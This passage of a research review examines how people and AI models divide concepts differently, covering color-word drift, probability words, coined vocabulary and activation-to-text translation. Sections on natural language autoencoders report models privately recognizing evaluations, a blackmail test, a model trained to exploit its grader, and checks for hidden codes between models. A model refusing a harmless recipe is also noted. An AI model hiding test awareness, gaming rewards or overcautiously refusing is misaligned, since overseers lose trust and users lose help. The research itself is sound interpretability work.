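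Style therefore explains only a small part of the gap. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to interpret the figures in similar ways from the start. If people and models interpret them differently, their categories differ, but the experiment can't rule out that the models misperceive the figures. Two copies of a model that misperceive a figure in the same way will still communicate successfully, much as two artificial agents trained together can share a code that is useless to anyone else. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) finds that pairs of models can succeed with tangrams without developing names specific to the pair. Asking both partners to point to the skater's "raised arm" would help distinguish a different interpretation from a visual mistake.

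### Color words that drift

Color allows a more direct test because researchers can map the shades each word covers. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on 12,400 examples from a game in which people named one of three color chips so that a partner could pick it out. The networks then played the same game with each other and learned from their successes.

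Zhang and colleagues measured the convexity and drift of the resulting words. Convexity is the share of a word's region that the word fills after the region is extended to include every shade between its members. Drift is the distance between the average shade the networks use a word for and the average shade people use it for. In one condition, the researchers repeated examples of rare words during the first stage of training so that the networks would learn them better.

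| Training | Right chip chosen | Words used | Convexity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 87% | 14 | 0.60 | 10 |
| Then games with one listener | 94% | 32 | 0.24 | 40 |
| Then games with 30 listeners | 92% | 22 | 0.31 | 49 |
| Games with 30 listeners, after extra examples of rare words | 92% | 30 | 0.37 | 38 |

As the networks got better at the game, their words moved away from human meanings and came to stand for different categories. This can't be plain error, since their performance improved. Their perception hadn't changed either, since they received the same information about colors throughout.

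The categories probably became scattered because the game didn't penalize scatter. Unlike the receiver in the model by Jäger and colleagues, the listener didn't lose more for a guess that was further off. It only had to choose among three chips, so "green" could cover a few odd shades of another color as long as the word didn't fit the other two chips. Playing with many listeners made the categories more compact, perhaps because a speaker can't develop a private code with 30 partners as easily as with one. But it also increased the drift, so more compact categories were not necessarily more like people's. People's own words scored only 0.32 on the same convexity measure.

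The experiment shows that an agent can start with human words and become harder for people to understand even as it communicates more and more successfully with other machines. Measuring only how accurately the machines communicate with each other would not reveal this change. The networks are far simpler than language models, and the experiment doesn't show that chatbots' color words drift.

### How likely is "likely"?

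People and models can both say in numbers what they mean by words for probability. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to place 11 such expressions on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they gave higher numbers than people for most of the rest. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. The difference may be larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the evidence for this is weak.

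This is a difference in word use, because both sides have the whole scale available and differ only in where they place a word on it. It can still affect decisions. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its reader has in mind, the reader will underestimate the risk of a side effect or the chance of a recovery.

The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. If a model means 51% when it tells a hiker that a storm is possible, a hiker who reads the word as 37% and would turn back only at 45% or more will keep going. But few people are close to the human average, because they tend to divide into those who take "possible" to mean close to zero and those who take it to mean about 50%. The models agree quite well with the second group, and the two groups are much further apart than the models are from the human average.

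Some models were also inconsistent with themselves. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Four small models did worse than if they had answered 50 every time, which would give an average error of 25. Such failures are errors rather than different definitions of the words. Another model made a different error when it put "almost certain" at 1, because it had estimated how likely the text of the question was to occur.

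The meaning of a probability word may also depend on the claim it qualifies. Petridis and colleagues describe a study by Belem and others in which models assigned the same word a higher probability when they judged the statement to be true. People did this too, but much less. A table of definitions would therefore not fully correct how a model interprets "likely".

### What people notice

Misunderstandings do less harm if someone notices them. In ordinary conversation, people stop to repair a problem about once every 1.4 minutes, according to research by Dingemanse and others cited in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026). The paper also cites a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie, which found that people are less likely to attempt a repair when they know their partner is artificial. These studies count attempts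 at repair, so they don't measure how many misunderstandings pass unnoticed.

Models don't reliably make up for this. Zeng and colleagues cite an analysis of chat logs by Shaikh and others, which found that models check for mutual understanding far less often than people do, and that early failures to check predict trouble later. In the basket game, GPT-5.2 instead asked for confirmation constantly, whether or not there was any doubt. In games between two copies, it sometimes placed the wrong basket even after its partner had answered the question.

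People who played with GPT-5.2 noticed that something was wrong. Those who followed its descriptions rated the improvement in their collaboration at 2.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.9 for those who followed a person's. Some asked for clarification and later gave up. But in their task it was often obvious that a description didn't fit, and they got feedback between rounds, whereas a person who asks a chatbot for medical advice may get neither kind of warning.

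People also find it hard to tell when a model is simply wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. When one answer was right and another wrong, people rated the right one as more likely to be correct only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that was missing from their explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

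Different concepts don't explain this gap, because people responded sensibly when an explanation began with "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

The better warnings did not help people answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and across these experiments they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, theirs was right in 33% of cases and the model's in 39%. Like the river's receiver, they would have benefited more from the warnings if they could have checked the answers themselves, for example by looking them up.

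## Putting a model's concepts into words people can use

When people and a model divide the world differently, the model can learn people's categories, people can learn the model's, or something can translate between them. Researchers have tried all three, but they have usually tested whether another model understood the result, and rarely whether people did.

### Adding words to a model's vocabulary

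In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines have different concepts. They expect a closer look to reveal differences even where a machine seems to have a human concept. They therefore treat understanding and controlling AI as a communication problem, and argue that it calls for new words to name human concepts for machines and machine concepts for people.

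Words that stay in use tend to be specific enough to be informative but general enough to be useful often. A word for the exact positions of the chairs around one table would be too specific. A new word can also combine with old ones, so someone who has learned it can ask for more of the thing it names or for its opposite. It can also discourage people from assuming that a model's concept matches a familiar human one. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a neural network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept its own label, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

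A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a new word to the model's vocabulary and put it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They pair each request with one answer that fits the concept and one that doesn't, and adjust the new word's embedding until the model favors the answers that fit. They change nothing else in the model, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

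In one experiment, researchers asked Gemma, an open model from Google, to "ensure" that its answers were 400 to 600 words long, or 600 to 1,000. It never succeeded with these instructions. When the researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word trained on answers of the right length, many more answers fell within the range.

Another new word stood for variety. Gemma had to guess the correct whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds it within 10 tries 69% of the time and within 40 tries more than 99% of the time. But Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding it in 100 tries. The researchers trained the new word on answers from a stronger model that had seen its own earlier answers and had to give a different one. Gemma's guesses varied much more when the request included this word.

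In these experiments, the model learned a word for a human category but probably not the category itself, because only the new word's embedding changed. Gemma must already have been able to write long answers and vary its guesses, but ordinary English didn't reliably get it to do so. The method therefore resembles explaining "middle" to a receiver who can already think of {3,4}, and it might not help a model that lacked the concept.

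Hewitt and colleagues also tried the other direction, creating a word for what Gemma itself considers a good answer. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, and trained the word on the best and worst. Gemma then scored answers that were "extremely good" in this sense 3.8 out of 5 on average, and "extremely not good" answers 3.2. When they asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, saying that some recipes are unsafe. Gemma often scored refusals lowest. A person can learn something about Gemma's standards from such examples, but has to guess where the boundary between good and bad answers lies.

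### Whether existing words are enough

One objection to coining new words for machine concepts is that people can describe new things by combining words they already have, so researchers need better descriptions instead. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept but reply that long descriptions stifle communication. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat".

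If this reply is right, new words are a convenience, and their usefulness depends on how often people use them. Suppose describing a concept takes 40 words each time, while teaching someone a new word for it takes 2,000 words of examples. The new word saves effort only after about 50 uses.

A follow-up study makes it possible to compare new words with descriptions directly. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts into a small version of Gemma and then asked it what they meant. Gemma listed synonyms and answered a questionnaire, and a stronger model condensed its answers into a written instruction. The researchers then put a synonym or the instruction in place of the new word and measured its effect as

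share of the gap closed = (score − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score).

For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, bringing the average down to about 2 sentences. A figure above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Long explanation | Best synonym |
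|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The explanations did nearly as well as the new words on average, and they fell behind only because of the word for using "like" too often. Without that row, the explanations average 92% and the new words 90%. These results support the objection, at least for concepts that people already have. They also partly support the reply, because no single existing word did as well as the new one.

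New words may help more when people have no ready description of a concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers that another model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. Prompts with the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples instead. For short answers and answers with many numbers, which are easier to recognize, the examples worked at least as well as the new words. But the researchers didn't test a long explanation of the harder concept, so existing words might have been enough for that one too.

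Some of Gemma's synonyms would make no sense to a person. For example, it offered "lack" as a synonym for the new word that meant a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini's answers from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never encountered the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An English word can evidently have a meaning shared by two models that human readers don't know about.

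A long explanation can also mislead people. The explanation of the new word for wrong answers is an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of random characters. This works well for producing wrong answers, and it closed 127% of the gap. But someone who read it would expect gibberish, whereas the word was meant to stand for incorrect answers in general. Putting an explanation back into the model tests its effect on the model's behavior, so an explanation can pass the test and still mislead people.

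### Turning internal states into text

To train a new word, someone has to choose a concept and collect examples of it, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to discover concepts that nobody has thought of. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that avoids this step. The method works on activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text.

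The method uses two additional copies of the model. One, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training repeats four steps:

1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record one of its activations, *h*.
2. The verbalizer receives *h* and writes a description.
3. The reconstructor reads the description and produces an estimate, *ĥ*.
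4. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer *ĥ* is to *h*, and the reconstructor adjusts to make its error smaller.

The original model never changes. The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained,

1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Before the joint training, both copies practice on summaries of the text that Claude Opus 4.5 has written, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

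The score doesn't show which information is missing. If a concept accounted for 1% of the variation in the activations, omitting it completely from the descriptions could lower the score by only 0.01, even if that concept was the one thing a person needed to know.

The verbalizer and reconstructor play a signaling game in which the activation is the state, the description is the message and the reconstruction is the receiver's guess. As in the model by Jäger and colleagues, both players share the same loss, which is squared distance. But the receiver here is a model, and the loss doesn't reward messages that people can understand. Good reconstruction therefore shows that the text gives the reconstructor information about the activation, but a code of characters meaningless to people could do that equally well.

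The descriptions stay readable mainly because of where training starts. Both copies learn from the practice summaries to use words with roughly their ordinary meanings, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from that usage. In early experiments without the practice, some runs began producing garbled text while reconstruction improved. Even with the practice, writing quality declined steadily during training.

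Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but weaker evidence against meanings that only models share, since a model's unusual associations with a word might survive translation.

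In this method, the verbalizer translates between the original model and people, much as semantic channel equalization does between two devices, so neither has to learn new categories. People can read the verbalizer's output without training, but it has to describe everything in words they already have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some of what an activation contains may be impossible to verbalize.

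### How accurate the descriptions are

The researchers tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew something the activation should contain. The descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

The researchers also tested whether changing a description would change what the model did. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet to complete whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, the carrots to cheese and "habit" to "house". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the researchers pushed the model's own activation in the direction of the difference. With a strong enough push, the model stopped rhyming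 with "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". This worked only about half the time, but the result links the description to something that affects the model's choice of rhyme.

In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. When they checked the data, they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

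The descriptions also make false claims at a "substantial rate", according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used a model to check their claims about the text Claude Opus 4.6 had been reading. The rate stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention.

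The signaling game suggests why training doesn't remove such errors. If the reconstructor treats the name of a particular source as a sign that the passage is about Korean history, the false detail helps it rebuild the activation. But the detail misleads a person who takes it literally, as "high" does at level 1 in the boating example.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Deleting individual claims from the descriptions hurt reconstruction most when the claims were true, and deleting false claims hurt it more when they were related to the passage than when they were unrelated. These differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Repetition is a more practical guide, because claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring words were more likely to be true.

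Claims about the passage are easy to check, but people most want claims about what a model represents internally, which are harder to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. The descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude recognized the test, although Claude never wrote this. Such signs appeared in less than 1% of real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test questions to be more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed about as common as before. The measure therefore changes in the expected direction, but it can miss a lot. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than Claude had openly stated, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 words or word fragments from each long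 response.

### Whether the descriptions help people

The most demanding test of the descriptions' usefulness involved a model with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, which gave it dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Auditors had to find the shared motive behind these habits. Anthropic reports that auditors with the descriptions succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

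This improvement on a difficult task shows that the descriptions can inform a model other than the reconstructor, which makes a private code between the two trained copies less likely. But the auditor was also an AI model, so the result doesn't show how much a person would learn from the descriptions.

The closest thing to a test with human readers was a check on an automated grader. Two of the researchers read 186 descriptions and decided whether each one referred to a test or benchmark, and they agreed with the grader 97% of the time. People and models therefore understood this aspect of the descriptions in much the same way, but their agreement doesn't show that the descriptions were true.

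A better test would show one group a transcript and another group the same transcript with descriptions, then ask both to predict what the model does next. It would also measure their confidence, because fluent text full of false details could make people more confident without making them more accurate, as longer explanations did in a study by Steyvers and colleagues.

The method's compute requirements limit who can use it. It generates about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to describe each activation, so describing every activation becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A person would also have to read the descriptions or rely on a model to summarize them.

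By December 2026, Anthropic was relying more on tools that translate a model's activations into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team had shifted from trying to account for all of a model's mechanisms to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey considers translating activations into text a tractable problem, and Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools with its deployed models. But the team doesn't yet trust these monitors enough to make them a main safeguard.

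### Teaching people a machine's concepts

People could also learn the machine's categories. The best-known attempt used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts that might be new to people. They compared its games with human games to find concepts missing from the human games, and kept only those they could teach to another AI program.

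They then taught the concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title, according to Hewitt and colleagues. The players had a fixed amount of time to study positions that illustrated a concept, along with some of the continuations AlphaZero had considered. All four performed better afterward than before.

The study thus tested people separately from machines, which work on activation descriptions has not yet done. But it tested only four players. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16. Because the study compared players with their own earlier results, it is also hard to tell whether they learned a concept or became familiar with the kind of position AlphaZero favors.

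The players may have found better moves without acquiring AlphaZero's concept, by learning a coarser one that was good enough for the test positions. A stricter test would include pairs of similar-looking positions in which AlphaZero's concept applies to only one. Because the researchers had discarded concepts that another program couldn't learn, we also can't tell from the result how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

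The players learned from examples, without needing a word for each concept. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, offers a theory of when this should be easy. In this theory, a speaker transmits a small seed, such as a few examples, rather than the whole category, and the listener rebuilds the category from the seed using their own experience. An English speaker can teach a Chinese speaker the word "horse" with a one-line translation, but would need a long description of the animal's anatomy and behavior to teach it to someone from a place without horses.

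Grandmasters are close to an ideal audience for AlphaZero's concepts because they know the same board and rules and have studied thousands of positions. Hewitt and colleagues similarly say that a new concept should lie just beyond what the learner already understands. A patient who asks an AI about an unfamiliar disease has much less to build on, so success with grandmasters is weak evidence of how well ordinary users could learn a model's concepts.

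### Repairing concepts in conversation

Most people who use an AI system won't take a course in its concepts. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes that people and AI systems resolve differences in interpretation during a task, and only as far as the task requires. The person, the system, or both may change their interpretation.

The main example is a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person wants bold shapes and very little text, but the AI produces bright colors and cartoons. If the person then asks for something "less childish", the AI might change the colors and leave all the text. The person sees only the finished poster and has to guess which part of the request the AI interpreted differently.

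Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that the AI should display its interpretation so the person can edit it. The display would list the features the AI is considering, such as color and typography, and the value it has chosen for each. It would also show how the features depend on one another and which matter most. The person could then add "amount of text" to the list, or say that being easy to read matters more than being original. They could also correct the interpretation indirectly, by mentioning that the poster will hang in a school hallway or by asking the AI to imagine a child seeing it from a distance.

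The exchange ends when the remaining differences no longer matter for the task, which is close to requiring a decision loss of zero. The person and the AI can still disagree about what children like, as long as they agree on what to do with the poster.

So far there is no direct evidence that the proposal works. Subramonyam and colleagues developed it in more than 200 hours of discussion and applied it to problems that users had reported with three earlier systems. One of these systems wrote quiz questions from textbook passages but had trouble identifying what was important. They suggest that it may have measured importance by how often a name appeared, while teachers cared about causes and central ideas. But they didn't test this diagnosis or try the repair with any teachers. They acknowledge that their examples don't establish that a difference in concepts caused the original problems,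 and that researchers still need to find out which repairs help.

The display may also be misleading. Subramonyam and colleagues don't assume that it faithfully reflects the model's internal workings, so a person might carefully correct a list that has little influence on the poster. Designers could check this by changing one item at a time and seeing whether the output changes to match, much as Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues put Gemma's explanations back into its prompts.
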